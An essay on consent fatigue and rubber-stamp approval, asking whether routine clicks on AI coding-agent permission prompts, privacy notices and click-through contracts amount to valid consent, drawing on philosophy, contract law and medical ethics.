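# Consent fatigue and rubber-stamp approval: when routine requests make consent hollow

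## What consent does, and what would make it hollow

Consent fatigue is the loss of care that sets in when people get too many requests for their agreement. The term is familiar from medical research, and writers now also apply it to cookie banners, online contracts and the approvals that AI agents request from their users. It matters to philosophers and lawyers because agreement changes what another party may do, and it is unclear whether it should do so when someone agrees without looking.

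Suppose a software developer is working with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, and then carries them out. The agent proposes its sixtieth command of the day. A box appears with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The developer picks "Yes" without reading any of it. The box comes from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, and sixty is a plausible number. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of such security decisions a day.

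The fifty-nine earlier commands did no harm, and this one probably won't either. But did the developer consent to it?

### What consent has to contain

Consent makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Surgery, for example, can be battery if the patient has not consented to it. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) likens this power to magic because people who consent create rights for others, sometimes with just a nod, much as people who make promises create obligations for themselves. For Hurd, this power depends on a state of mind. That state is not sufficient, because a child, or an adult acting under duress, may be in it without changing what others are permitted to do.

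The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that "consent" in English can mean either a state of mind or a behaviour, and that medicine seems to require at least some outward expression, even if only holding still for the syringe. The developer did express consent outwardly, so the doubt is only about their state of mind.

A person also consents to an action as it is described to them, and agent prompts leave out part of the description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of damage that agents did to users' files, points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run, so a developer who read the whole prompt would still not know what the approval covered.

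Ethicists usually set three conditions for valid consent, meaning agreement that changes what another party may do. Ploug and Holm (2013), in *Informed consent and routinisation*, state them for a patient facing a medical procedure. The patient must receive and understand adequate information, must be competent to think through the consequences and decide on that basis, and must not be coerced, manipulated or otherwise unduly influenced. Schermer, Custers and van der Hof (2014), in *The crisis of consent*, add that the person consenting must have the authority to do so. In their example, a friend who takes the Queen's crown with my consent is still a thief. Similarly, a developer who approves a change to an employer's database may not be the person entitled to permit it.

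The developer approving the sixtieth command meets most of these conditions. The developer is competent, and nobody applied any pressure; the agent did not even argue for the command. The problem is with information. The command was disclosed on the screen, but the developer approved it without understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, while others think there is no autonomous authorisation without comprehension. Ploug and Holm go further and argue that routine can defeat consent even when all three conditions hold.

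### Authorising something and satisfying the rules

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent".

In one sense, consent is autonomous authorisation. A person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. The person takes on some responsibility for what follows and hands over the authority to do it, and must understand that authorising does this. Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with a patient who assents without authorising anything, simply submitting to the doctor's orders much as a child submits to punishment from a school principal.

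The other meaning is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of the institution that asks for it. These rules mostly govern the party seeking consent, because an institution can check whether a clinic disclosed the risks far more easily than whether the patient understood them. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp cite, for example, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not. Hospital staff called getting a signature "consenting the patient".

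A person can autonomously authorise something without giving legally effective consent, and the reverse is also possible. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin after long thought and detailed talks with the transplant team. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because the state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one.

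Hollow consent is the reverse of Carol's case. The person's agreement is formally in order but reflects no judgment on their part about what they are agreeing to. The North Carolina patient gave this kind of consent, and the developer appears to have done so too.

The hedge "on the face of things" is necessary because Faden and Beauchamp allow people to authorise broadly. A patient can autonomously hand every medical decision to a physician. Similarly, a developer might decide in the morning that nothing the agent does inside a disposable test environment can do harm, and then approve sixty commands unread on that basis. Those approvals would not be hollow, because the earlier judgment covered them all. An approval is hollow when the person has made no such judgment, at the prompt or before it, but an observer who sees only the click cannot tell whether they made one.

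Faden and Beauchamp use autonomous authorisation as the benchmark for judging an institution's consent rules, but they decline to set a minimum percentage of genuine authorisations that acceptable rules must produce. Other things being equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer non-autonomous ones. Hollow consents are false positives, meaning non-autonomous authorisations that the rules accept. This test is practical for software too, because designers can use it to compare prompts without requiring every click to be thoughtful.

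It is unclear whether any of this applies to software. In 1986, Faden and Beauchamp confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research for historical reasons, though they conceded that a wider use could include withdrawing money from a bank account or hiring a human agent. Schermer and his co-authors find that European data-protection law rests on the same idea of autonomous authorisation. At least one maker of coding agents also uses the word "consent". According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, the manual for its command-line agent, some prompt options "save your consent so you aren't asked again".

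### Four ways of not looking

Writers use several terms for approval without attention, often interchangeably. They differ in ways that matter for the evidence.

"Consent fatigue" has changed its meaning. In the literature on biobanks, which store tissue and data for future research, it meant that people who receive too many requests stop agreeing. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* (2017) lists the expected symptoms as fewer people signing up and more dropping out, and *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* (2023) also connects the term with withdrawals from studies. Ploug and Holm remarked that their own subject, a growing likelihood of saying yes, was almost the opposite. However, *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (2022) uses "consent fatigue" for routinely clicking to agree, and cites Ploug and Holm for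 it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) applies the phrase to people who approve the actions of AI agents. This section concerns the newer sense, and evidence about one sense should not be used to support claims about the other. People who tire of a biobank's requests and leave have still made a choice and give it nothing further, whereas those who keep clicking give the other party everything it asks for.

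Ploug and Holm use "routinisation" to mean giving or refusing consent as an "unreflective, habitual act". They distinguish a habit that stays with one kind of decision, such as a chronically ill patient's regular blood test, from one that spreads to decisions that differ in substance, such as the various blood tests of a pregnancy. It is less worrying for the developer to approve `npm test` by reflex for the fortieth time than to approve a file-deleting command by the same reflex because the box looks the same.

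Habituation is a narrower idea from psychology, in which a response weakens because the stimulus has been repeated. It concerns attention more than decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, draws on earlier research in which people paid less attention to security dialogues after seeing them repeatedly. Habituation could well be how consent becomes routine, but people can also stop noticing a dialogue for other reasons, or notice it and approve out of weariness. The remedies would differ too, because a redesigned dialogue might regain people's attention but would do little for someone who has seen it and no longer cares.

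Rubber-stamp approval happens when someone whose job is to review requests approves them as a matter of course. It doesn't require repeated requests. A manager can rubber-stamp the first request of the morning out of deference or haste, or because a colleague has a good record. So a finding that people approve agents' commands without checking them does not, on its own, show that the volume of requests was the reason.

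A high approval rate does not show whether users are reviewing requests or approving them automatically. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Suppose that one request in a hundred is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, even though the first refuses every harmful request and the second refuses none. The share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses, or catch rate, is much better evidence, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to know which requests were harmful.

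### Privacy notices, contracts and agent prompts

Most of the evidence on hollow consent comes from three settings.

Privacy notices are the oldest large-scale example online. Under the regime known as notice and choice, a firm discloses what it does with personal data, and the user's agreement makes the practice legitimate. Custers, Dechesne and colleagues observe in *Consent and Privacy* (2018) that people who download apps consent to the privacy policies "almost automatically". Visitors see a similar request in cookie banners on one website after another.

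Click-through agreements are standard contract terms that a customer accepts by pressing a button, usually without reading them. Strictly speaking, accepting them is entering a contract, not giving consent, and contract law has its own tests for when a person is bound. Ploug and Holm still take routine agreement to contracts as prima facie evidence that consent has also become routine.

Agent permission prompts are the newest kind of consent request. In Claude Code, the model writes a command, and the surrounding program, which the model does not control, checks it against the user's rules. The program looks first for a rule that forbids the command, then for one that requires asking the user, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, mostly run without a prompt. If nothing else determines whether the command can run, the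 program stops and asks the user. Choosing "Yes" runs the command once, while "No" cancels it and lets the user give the agent a reason.

The box often also lets the user say yes and not be asked again. For the test command, this saves a rule that allows later commands beginning with `npm test` in every future session on the same project. This is a standing permission, an approval the user gives once for a whole class of later actions. Other products offer different options. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists four buttons, which allow an action once, allow it for the session, allow it always, or reject it. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to the VS Code editor, describes letting users choose both how broad an approval is (one exact command, a family of commands, or all of them) and how long it lasts.

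Some products also offer an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, so a developer on one of those plans who still answers sixty prompts a day has probably chosen to. Frequent prompting was the norm a few months earlier. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that four relied on frequent prompting at least some of the time.

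Of the three settings, agent prompts should be the easiest for meaningful consent. A website that shows a banner usually benefits if the visitor agrees, and refusing a contract usually means going without the service. A developer who refuses a command loses very little, the request concerns one action, and any damage is likely to affect the developer's own work. Agent prompts are also far more frequent. If approval becomes hollow even here, a one-sided bargain is unlikely to be the cause. The number of prompts is then a serious possible cause, along with prompts that are hard to understand and agents that are usually right.

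That suspicion conflicts with a common view of AI and consent, which focuses on persuasion. On this view, there is a persuasive-capability threshold. When an AI system is more persuasive than that, people's agreement to its requests no longer counts as consent, because the system has in effect produced the agreement itself and people are not free from undue influence. Below the threshold, consent is supposed to be safe.

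The rival thesis is that a high volume of requests makes consent hollow sooner, without any persuasion. An agent that never argues for anything could collect sixty hollow approvals in a day by asking sixty times. The thesis assumes that approval without judgment fails as consent, a moral and legal claim that many philosophers and most contract lawyers would dispute. It also assumes that repetition is what removes the judgment, which experiments can test.

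## The argument that too many requests undo consent

The claim that volume alone can make consent hollow rests on five premises:

1. Consent changes what another party may do because it expresses the person's own judgment about what that party proposes.
2. Judging a request takes time and attention, and people have a limited supply of both.
3. When requests pass a certain number, the person stops judging each one.
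4. The person keeps agreeing anyway.
5. No earlier judgment covers the requests that the person has stopped judging.

If all five premises hold, many of the agreements given after that number of requests are hollow, and the other party has less permission than its record of clicks suggests.

The first premise is a moral claim. The rest are claims about what people do, so evidence can count against them. The fourth premise excludes people who tire of requests and walk away, as in the biobank sense of consent fatigue. The fifth excludes cases like the disposable test environment, where the developer has judged all the commands in advance.

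Writers who accept the argument disagree mainly about why people stop judging requests. People may not have the time, reading the requests may not be worth the trouble, or saying yes may have become a habit.

### More requests than anyone could read

The best-known legal version is *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) by the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2013. Solove criticises what he calls privacy self-management, in which the law gives people rights to notice, access and consent, and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data. Their agreement then legitimises nearly anything a firm wants to do. He divides the problems with this system into cognitive and structural ones.

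Most people don't read privacy notices. Those who do read them don't understand them, those who understand them usually lack the expertise to weigh the consequences, and even an expert's decision may be biased. For example, people take more risks with their information when they feel in control, whether or not they are. Solove compares these cognitive problems to Kafka's story of a man facing an endless series of doorkeepers, each more powerful than the last. He thinks shorter notices don't help much, because they leave out the detail needed for an informed decision.

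Better education might still fix some of this. The structural problems are worse because they remain even for someone who is rational, unbiased and fully informed. The most important one here is scale. When Solove was writing, the average American visited about a hundred websites a month, and many other companies held data on people who had never heard of them. Solove compares the user to a student whose professors each assign a reasonable evening's reading. The student can manage one assignment but not five or six on the same evening, even though no single professor has done anything wrong. Similarly, privacy notices can be too many to read even when each one is clear and honest.

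*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long Americans would need to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From Nielsen's traffic data, McDonald and Cranor estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The article's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its inputs produce 244.) McDonald and Cranor valued working time at twice the average wage and leisure at a quarter of it, which put the national cost at $781 billion a year. By comparison, the entire American online advertising market was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

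These figures are old, and the number of sites was a rough estimate even then, because Nielsen published only weekly and monthly counts. McDonald and Cranor also pointed out that people who worry only about credit card theft needn't read the policy of a site that takes no card numbers. Skimming each policy for the answer to one basic question would cut the total to 154 hours. But that is still nearly four working weeks, and policies have grown since. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a count showing that the policies of the twenty most-used apps in 2018 averaged 3,964 words. At that length, the original calculation would give about 386 hours.

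Solove's other structural problems, such as aggregation, have less to do with time. In aggregation, someone combines harmless facts that a person revealed at different times and infers another that the person never disclosed. In Solove's example, someone has given away 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without harm. The 50,001st is just as innocuous, but it allows a new algorithm to deduce a 50,002nd that does real damage. Reading the relevant notice carefully would not have helped, because nobody could have predicted the deduction. The deduction might even have been beneficial, for example by revealing that the person was at risk of a deadly disease.

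People also have to assess the harm too early. They get the benefit of sharing data immediately, while any damage comes later and is usually slight. Solove compares most privacy violations to bee stings, which are trivial individually but can kill in the hundreds or thousands. Someone who decides about one disclosure at a time, years before any harm, has no good way to account for the total.

Aggregation and delayed harm would be problems even for a person who received two requests a year and had a day to think about each. They are good reasons to doubt that privacy consent is informed, but they don't show that the number of requests is to blame. Only the argument from scale directly supports the claim that too many requests undo consent.

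Aggregation is also a problem with agent prompts. Permission to read a folder and permission to send data to a website may each look harmless, but together they can let the folder's contents leave the machine. The developer can at least scroll back and see both approvals in the same session, which Solove's web user can't do with ten years of disclosures to different firms.

### When reading stops paying

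People may stop reading well before they run out of time. McDonald and Cranor assumed that people skip a policy when the effort of reading it outweighs the benefit they expect. A small model can express this idea exactly, without assumptions about boredom, habit or bias.

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, and *d* the chance that reading a harmful request reveals the harm, so that the person refuses. Let *L* be the loss that refusing avoids, and *c* the cost of reading one request. Reading pays only if

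*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Spending 20 seconds reading a request costs about $0.20 in working time, at the $35.86 an hour that McDonald and Cranor used. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and reading exposes half of the harmful ones, reading is worthwhile only if approving a harmful request would cost the reader more than $400.

If the agent makes ten times as many harmless requests and the same number of harmful ones, the chance that any one request is harmful falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the threshold rises to about $4,000. The harmful requests are no better disguised than before, and nobody has argued for them. But if the possible loss is $1,000, it now makes sense for a developer to skip all the prompts, when before it made sense to read them.

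| Case | *p* | *d* | *c* | Reading pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/1,000 | 0.5 | $0.20 | $400 |
| Ten times as many harmless requests | 1/10,000 | 0.5 | $0.20 | $4,000 |
| Ten times as many requests of both kinds | 1/1,000 | 0.5 | $0.20 | $400 |
| Prompts that rarely reveal the harm | 1/1,000 | 0.05 | $0.20 | $4,000 |
| A two-second glance that catches a tenth of the harm | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | $0.02 | $200 |

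The model supports the volume thesis less than it may seem to. If harmful requests multiply as fast as harmless ones, the threshold doesn't move. It is dilution, a higher share of harmless requests, that discourages reading. The number of requests matters only when reading them starts to displace something else. Sixty prompts at twenty seconds each take twenty minutes, which a developer can probably spare. Six hundred take more than three hours, and by then each further prompt takes time from work the developer cares about more, so *c* goes up.

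Unclear prompts can do as much damage as extra ones. A box that shows `python3 setup.py` but not what the script does has a low *d*, and cutting *d* to a tenth raises the threshold as much as cutting *p* to a tenth. The table also shows that a reasonable person may glance at a prompt they wouldn't read. A glance takes little time, so it can be worthwhile even if it misses most of the harm.

The model doesn't justify skipping a prompt when the developer has a lot to lose. If a bad command could cost the developer $50,000, reading a prompt would save $25 on average and cost twenty cents, even if only one request in 1,000 is harmful. If the loss would instead fall mostly on others, such as an employer or the customers whose data leaks, the developer has little reason to read the prompt, because *L* in the model is the reader's own loss.

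Privacy policies fit the model fairly well. Ten minutes of reading at home costs about $0.75 at the leisure rate that McDonald and Cranor used. If one policy in ten contained a harmful term and reading caught half of those terms, reading would be worthwhile only if a harmful term cost the reader more than about $15. That calculation assumes that the reader can avoid the harm by refusing. Someone who refuses a website's terms often loses the service, which reduces the gain from reading.

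### Habit and the room for reflection

If people approve requests without reading them even when reading would clearly be worth the effort, something other than effort must explain it. Ploug and Holm suggest habit. Their argument starts from personal autonomy, the freedom to form and act on one's own reasons and purposes. People reflect to form plans and to check whether a particular act would serve those plans. When a doctor asks for consent, the patient has a chance to make this check. Routinised consent is by definition unreflective, so a patient who gives it misses that chance, and the request no longer protects their autonomy.

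Ploug and Holm think too many requests can undo consent even when a patient is informed, competent and free of undue influence. An example of this needs a person who understands the request but still doesn't think about it. People who click through terms they haven't read don't fit, because their consent is already open to objection on the grounds that they are uninformed, whether or not they clicked out of habit.

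A chronically ill patient who has had the same blood test every month for years might qualify. The patient knows what the test is for and holds out an arm while talking about the weather. All three conditions hold and the patient does not reflect, but does not seem to have lost anything by this. They thought about the test once, and if nothing has changed since, that judgment still stands. Ploug and Holm would call these monthly decisions materially identical.

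The argument is stronger in antenatal care, their example of decisions that differ materially from one another. Suppose a pregnant woman has had several routine blood tests, and the next one screens for a serious condition in the fetus. The midwife explains this, and the woman understands it well enough to repeat it back. She agrees out of habit, as she did to the earlier test for iron, without asking herself whether she would want to know the result. Her consent is valid by the usual standards, but the request was supposed to give her a chance to consider that difficult question, and she didn't consider it.

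This case is convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Ploug and Holm's claim that consent may lose its protective function whenever it becomes routine. Repeating a considered answer to the same question seems mostly harmless. The harm comes when people, out of habit, give an old answer to a new question. An agent's sixty prompts rarely all ask for the same permission, so the worry applies to them.

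The definition covers refusals too. Someone who rejects every cookie banner by reflex exercises no more judgment than someone who accepts them all. Habitual refusal may be a poor exercise of autonomy, but unlike habitual acceptance, it gives the website no new permission.

### How stricter rules can weaken consent

In *The crisis of consent*, Schermer, Custers and van der Hof argued against lawmakers' inclination to demand clearer agreement when people agree without thinking. In 2014, when they were writing, the European Union was preparing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the draft called for explicit consent. They expected this stricter requirement to increase what they call "consent desensitisation", so that each agreement would protect people less. The draft also carried heavy fines, up to 5% of a firm's annual turnover in the European Parliament's version, which would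 give firms good reason to ask for consent whenever they were in doubt.

Later developments mostly fit the prediction. Solove says current law requires a firm that relies on consent to get a separate opt-in for each purpose, so one company may have to ask the same person several questions. He concludes that "the more that privacy law relies on consent, the less reliable consent becomes". In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, acknowledged that people who get many consent requests a day may suffer "click fatigue". It warned that they stop reading the questions and the requests no longer work as warnings. The board offered no remedy but said firms had a duty to find one.

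In the board's guidance, regulators admit the problem but don't measure it. Europe's experience is also a poor test of whether the number of requests alone undoes consent, because firms can design a cookie banner to get a quick yes. Solove notes that requests also tend to arrive when people want to read an article or watch a video and will agree to almost anything that clears the screen.

Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, suggests that lawmakers keep adding requests because they overlook the burden on the people who must answer them. Regulators routinely estimate the burden that a rule places on firms. They have no equivalent estimate of what she calls the consent burden, the costs and harms that fall on individuals when the law uses their consent to control firms. A rule that lets firms ask permission instead of banning a practice seems to impose little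 burden only because nobody adds up the time people spend answering. Corren calls such rules "command-and-consent". They prescribe how a firm must ask, but what the firm may do depends largely on the answer.

Part of the burden of consent comes before the click, when a person gathers information and decides. The rest comes afterwards, and the other versions of the argument barely cover it. A person who has agreed may lose legal rights and remedies, and may also feel bound by an agreement they never considered. In Corren's view, consent moves responsibility for a bad outcome from the firm to the individual. The same could happen to a developer whose sixtieth approval wipes a database, since the log will show that the developer said yes.

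Corren proposes that regulators review the consent burden before they adopt a rule. They would ask what harmful conduct the rule is meant to limit and whether it relies on consent to do so. Then they would subtract every protection that firms could get around by obtaining consent, and see what was left. This exercise is also useful for permission systems. If an agent needs only a developer's click to reach a customer database, and the developer has already clicked the same box fifty-nine times, the database may have little protection.

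In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog argue that digital consent is most reliable when people are rarely asked to choose, can vividly imagine the possible harm, and have an incentive to take the choice seriously. Consent becomes more suspect the further a situation falls from these conditions. So consent doesn't fail at a fixed number of requests, and the third premise is better read as describing a gradual decline.

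By these standards the developer's situation is mixed. Sixty prompts a day is frequent. The harm is vivid when the command deletes a folder and faint when it is `npm test`. The incentive is strong if the developer's own work is at stake and weaker if the files belong to someone else. A study that found developers approving harmful commands would therefore have to control for vividness and incentive before it could attribute the approvals to the number of prompts.

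In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that over the past fifty years American law has come to rely more on consent while the conditions that make consent meaningful have weakened. They describe the result as a systemic crisis and expect that reforms to the consent rules alone will typically fail. Their argument supports the suspicion that a better-worded request won't solve much.

But it also counts against the number of requests as a general explanation. Levinson and Pozen find the same trouble in the law of sexual relations, collective bargaining, criminal punishment and relations between states, and states are not asked to agree to treaties many times a day. They attribute the trouble to unequal power, unequal information, errors of reasoning and political polarisation. By "crisis" they mean a loss of public confidence in consent. They say they know of no polling data that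 would measure this loss, so they rely on signs of discontent in various fields. If they are right, consent can become hollow with very few requests, and anyone who blames the number of requests has to show that it made things worse.

### Whether not reading is itself a choice

A good reply to this argument is that people who don't read requests have decided how to use their attention, which is up to them. If reading a prompt takes more time than it is likely to save, a developer who clicks through is managing the day sensibly. It would be strange to say that the developer failed to exercise autonomy by making a good decision about their own time.

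Proponents of the volume argument concede part of this. Ploug and Holm allow that someone may skip the terms because they have had good experiences with a provider, or because little could go wrong. That person may well have thought about whether to use the service in general, so the routinisation is perhaps less severe. Solove says that people who ignore privacy notices can still care about privacy, and that they are perhaps not wrong to avoid decisions they are poorly equipped to make.

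The reply clearly works where the fifth premise fails, as in the disposable test environment. The volume argument does not apply to someone who has thought about a class of requests and decided to permit them all.

However, people can decide not to read a request without deciding to approve it. Someone with no time for cookie banners could refuse every one. The developer approves because refusals hold up the work and nearly all the requests are fine. That is a judgment about typical requests, and the harmful request is not typical. People who leave their front door unlocked because burglaries are rare may be making a reasonable decision about risk, but they haven't invited the burglar in. The comparison is imperfect because the developer did click "Yes", while the homeowner said nothing to anyone. Still, it illustrates the difference between accepting a risk and permitting an act, which the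 rational-inattention reply tends to obscure.

The developer also needs some basis for thinking that harmful requests are rare. Fifty-nine harmless commands are weak evidence, because even if 5% of requests were harmful, a harmless run that long would still turn up about one time in twenty. At a 5% rate, with the other figures as before, reading each request would be worthwhile whenever the possible loss was more than $8. The developer may have better grounds for not reading, such as a good backup or colleagues' long experience with the same agent, and then the decision starts to look like a real judgment. Web users are in a worse position because, if Solove is right about aggregation, they can't estimate the loss at all.

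It also matters who decides how many requests there are. In the model, a firm could make it rational for customers to stop reading by surrounding one bad request with thousands of harmless ones. The customers would be responding sensibly, but so is someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint, and the robber still doesn't have permission to take it. Padding a list of requests is much milder than robbery, but the comparison shows that the customers' being rational not to read can't settle whether the firm has their permission. The point has less force against the makers of coding agents, who generally add prompts to protect the user and have little to gain from wearing the user down.

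The hardest problem for the reply is that a person who doesn't read requests can't notice when one falls outside what they meant to permit. Suppose the developer's policy is to approve any command that stays within the test environment. If the environment is properly sealed off, the developer can follow this policy without reading the commands, because the software keeps them all inside. Otherwise, the developer has to read each command to find out whether the policy covers it, which they have decided not to do.

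## The argument that unread consent still counts

Contract lawyers have dealt with unread consent since printed forms became common. Customers who sign without reading can't tell when a clause goes beyond what they meant to accept, but courts usually enforce it anyway. Several philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about medical consent for different reasons. Both groups accept that people don't read or understand everything they agree to, but think their agreement can often still be valid.

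### What a click means to a court

American courts mostly follow the objective theory of contract, on which people agree to something by behaving as if they agree. Inattention and private reservations make no difference. *Contract as Exchange*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes the test as whether the other party could reasonably think that the person meant to accept. Under a related rule, the duty to read, a signature covers every term in the document, including the ones the signer skipped. People who break this "duty" aren't punished, but they are still bound by the terms.

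The main reason for the objective approach is that other people need something to rely on. A seller who ships a laptop after a customer clicks "I agree" knows about the click but not what the customer was thinking. If customers could cancel by proving they hadn't been paying attention, the seller would never know which sales were binding. Solove reports that the legal scholar Brian Bix sides with the objective approach because asking what each party really had in mind could throw modern commerce into chaos.

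*Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991) is a leading older case. A passenger from Washington State slipped and fell on a cruise ship and sued near home, but a clause printed on her ticket required lawsuits to be filed in Florida. The US Supreme Court enforced the clause even though nobody had negotiated it, but said judges should check such clauses for fundamental fairness.

Most disputes over online agreements are about the design of the page. The law professor Goldman, in *The Sixth Circuit Wades Into Online TOS Formation*, quotes a federal appeals court that arranged web agreements along a scale. At one end are "clickwrap", or click-through, agreements, which the court thought any reasonable person would recognise as the offer of a bargain. "Browsewrap" agreements put the terms behind a link and treat use of the site as acceptance. Courts often refuse to enforce these because users don't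 know that anyone has proposed a contract. The hard cases are hybrids, where a notice near a button says that pressing it for another purpose, such as registering, also accepts the terms.

The case before that court was a hybrid. A visitor to a loan-comparison website had sued, and Rocket Mortgage wanted the dispute to go to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. According to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's review of recent rulings, a district court refused, partly because of the small font, muted text and distracting elements on the page. The appeals court reversed this. It found that the notice was conspicuous enough and that the visitor's clicks showed assent on the first and third visits to the site. (The page had a different format on the second visit.)

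Other appeals courts have ruled both ways. The Fourth Circuit (2025) sent two users of a streaming service to arbitration because they had reasonable notice that registering meant accepting the terms. A month later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found no contract. As Mondaq's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* explains, one page had a "connect now" button but didn't tell users what clicking it would commit them to. In both rulings, the judges discussed fonts and buttons at length but said very little about what the plaintiffs were thinking.

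The results can be harsh. Carlton Fields' *New York Court of Appeals Upholds Web-Based "Clickwrap" Agreement* describes a passenger who sued Uber over a personal injury in 2020. The following January, Uber emailed millions of users about new terms. When the passenger next opened the app, a pop-up asked the passenger to agree to the terms, and they ticked the box and pressed "Confirm". New York's highest court held, over a vigorous dissent, that this created a valid agreement to arbitrate. Proskauer reports that in February 2026 a federal court in Indiana reached a similar result in the case of a cryptocurrency scam victim who had accepted an operator's terms on the screen of a Bitcoin ATM.

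Some scholars see nothing odd in holding people to terms they haven't read. Barnes argues in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness* that contract law often binds people who know only part of what they are agreeing to. For example, someone who makes a deal knowing that they lack information about it generally can't undo it later by pleading a mistake.

### Agreeing to terms nobody read

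Reliance explains why the shop should be able to count on the sale, but not really why the customer should be bound by clause 43, which the shop knows the customer never saw.

Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of America's Uniform Commercial Code, conceded that customers do not assent to individual clauses in the small print. He argued that they assent specifically to the terms they bargained over, such as the price, and to the broad type of deal. They also give "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided its terms are not "unreasonable or indecent" and do not undercut the terms the customer bargained over. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) treats this argument as the basis of most current law.

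Judges can enforce these limits by striking a term as unconscionable, usually because the firm hid it or pressured the customer and the term is also oppressive. In one case that Hillman and Rachlinski cite, a New York court struck down a computer maker's requirement that customers pay $4,000 in advance for arbitration, with only half refundable if they won. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, also excludes any term that the firm has reason to believe the customer would have rejected if they had known about it.

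Signing a standard form without reading it can be sensible. Firms in the same industry tend to use similar terms, and the clerk has no power to change them. Most firms also care about their reputation, and if a few careful customers read the form, firms may compete for them by offering everyone better terms. Customers may also expect courts to strike down outrageous terms.

But Hillman and Rachlinski point out a free-rider problem. Each customer does best by leaving the reading to others, so there may be too few readers to keep firms honest. Firms might also identify those few and offer better terms only to them. And people's trust may be misplaced. In one study, tenants tended to believe their leases were more favourable than they were.

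The legal theorist Randy Barnett defends unread agreement more boldly. In *Consenting to Form Contracts*, Barnett (2002) argues that contracts rest on a manifested intention to be legally bound, which a person can have without knowing the details. Many critics of standard forms instead think of a contract as a set of promises, and it is hard to see how anyone could promise to do things they have never heard of. Barnett imagines committing to do whatever a close friend, at his request, writes down and seals in an envelope, which may be rash but is coherent.

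Even agreeing to the envelope's unread contents has limits, since a close friend presumably won't ask for a murder. Barnett accepts that judges may scrutinise some terms in standard forms more closely than they would in a negotiated contract. According to Ching, in *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, scholars' views of what unread agreement covers range from everything except the radically unexpected to only what the parties specifically negotiated. Barnett's view is near the first of these.

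Llewellyn's scheme would fit coding agents fairly well. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test has specifically agreed to that task. Unread approvals along the way could count as blanket assent to the ordinary steps, such as editing the relevant files, but not to uploading the company's customer list. The scheme is harder to enforce with agents because some of their actions can't be undone. A judge can strike an arbitration clause years after the customer clicked, and the customer can then go to court, but invalidating a command after it has deleted a folder doesn't restore the folder.

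### Disclosure without understanding

In medicine, the case for accepting imperfectly understood consent starts from the fact that participants in clinical trials often don't understand what researchers have told them. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their cancer and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent requires understanding everything that researchers must disclose, much medical research proceeds without valid consent.

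Few ethicists draw that conclusion. In one exercise, a panel of experts agreed on a list of facts that people must understand before donating to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand every fact after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel members were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand them.

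Millum and Bromwich defend the experts' reluctance with a pair of cases. In one, a researcher knows of two risks of a drug. She discloses both, adds that there may be others, and the participant understands and agrees. In the other, she says the same things but conceals a third risk she knows of. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, yet the consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. So the difference must come from what the researcher did. By withholding the third risk, she took illegitimate control of the participant's decision.

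On their account, disclosure is mainly a safeguard against this kind of control. Researchers must disclose what they know if they have reason to think it relevant and the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. They must also put it in a form the participant can understand. Explaining the risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish is no better than not explaining them at all.

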